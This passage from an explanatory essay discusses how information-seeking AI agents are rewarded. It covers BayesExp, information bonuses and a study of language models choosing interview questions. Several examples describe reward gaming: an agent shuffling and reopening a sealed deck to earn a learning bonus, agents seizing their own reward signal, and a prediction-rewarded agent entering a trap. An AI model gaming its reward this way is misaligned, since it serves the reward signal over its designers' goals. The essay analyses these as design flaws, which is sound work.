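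An agent can also alternate between seeking information and seeking reward, which avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and otherwise pursues reward. The threshold falls over time, but slowly enough that the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. In the long run, its average reward approaches the best possible in a wide class of environments. But the agent ignores reward while it explores, and this guarantee doesn't rule out a bad experiment that could do serious damage.

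Facts can also be lasting and learnable but useless. The essay *More accurate models can be worse* describes a hungry tourist who has a book of every resident's address instead of a map. The book contains more information than the map but doesn't help the tourist find lunch. Suppose the book places 100,000 people among 1,024 blocks, at 10 bits each, while the map places 50 restaurants and sights. The book contains a million bits, and the map contains 500. If the map is worth 5 to the tourist, an agent with an information bonus will choose the map over the book only if the bonus is below about 0.000005 per bit. At that rate, the bonus for the whole map is only 0.0025, which is too small to encourage useful exploration.

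The essay's second example suggests that more information may not help even on average across many possible goals. A prisoner trades the city book for a library about the machinery that will kill anyone who enters the wrong password, then learns that the password was in the city book. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the smaller source was better for nearly all of them. A commenter suggests having the agent choose what to study based on its reward, and using prediction errors only to update its model. This would probably help, but it works by making information instrumental again.

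An agent can also change what there is to learn. Orseau argues that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked, because an agent already knows anything it plants in its environment. This is an important advantage over agents that might take control of their own reward signal. But an agent could still shuffle a deck of cards, seal it in a box, and then open the box to learn the order. The order is a fact that lasts until the next shuffle, and learning it provides about 226 bits, so at 0.1 per bit the agent would gain 22.6 from each shuffle. Orseau's later agent avoids this problem if shuffling is random under all its models, because learning the order then gives it no information about which model is true. An agent rewarded simply for learning about stable objects would still gain from shuffling the deck.

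Rewarding accurate predictions causes the opposite problem. Orseau notes that an agent with this goal might enter a trap where every observation is the same, because it could predict them all perfectly. An information-seeking agent gives no value to entering the trap because it would learn nothing there.

### Interviews with no score

Sometimes a person wants an agent to gather information without a particular decision in mind. A journalist or an oral historian may not know in advance which answers will matter. De Lima and Yang (October 2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of asking a job candidate two questions, whether they would relocate and whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can provide one bit of information, but a recruiter cares much more about relocation. A fixed list of questions isn't enough either, because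 the candidate might unexpectedly mention having worked at NASA, and the interviewer would want to ask more about that.

De Lima and Yang asked 11 open-weight language models whether each of 142 short arguments about controversial topics was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. A model's score was the probability it assigned to "Yes". The correlations between models' scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. All the models gave high scores to an argument about multi-party systems when the topic was whether to adopt one. When the topic was opposing collectivism, three models scored the same argument at 0.97 or above, while three others scored it close to zero.

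These differences added up over a simulated interview. At each of 100 steps, the program gave the model seven views the respondent might hold, usually four on the current topic and three on others, and asked the respondent about the one the model scored highest. The respondent confirmed each view half the time, at random. The models had no instructions on whether to explore one subject in depth or cover many. Phi-4-mini covered an average of 23 topics and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice.

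The wording of the instructions mattered too. When the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, giving Qwen2.5-14B the interview so far lowered its average score for near-repeats of confirmed views from 0.82 to 0.26. Without that instruction, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. Some smaller models did not account for repetition even when the prompt mentioned it.

The study has no measure of a good interview, so it can't show which model was the better interviewer. The simulation also leaves out question wording and how real people respond. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger systems may behave differently. Despite these limits, when a designer lets a model choose the questions, the model's choices also determine which information is treated as worth having.

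The designer could often make some of those judgments explicit. A recruiter will eventually decide whom to hire, and a newspaper's readers may decide how to vote. The designer could list several likely decisions, estimate how much each answer would improve them, and average the estimates, weighted by how likely each decision is. For a recruiter, this would rank a question about relocation above one about coffee, but it would still give no value to a story that people simply enjoy hearing.
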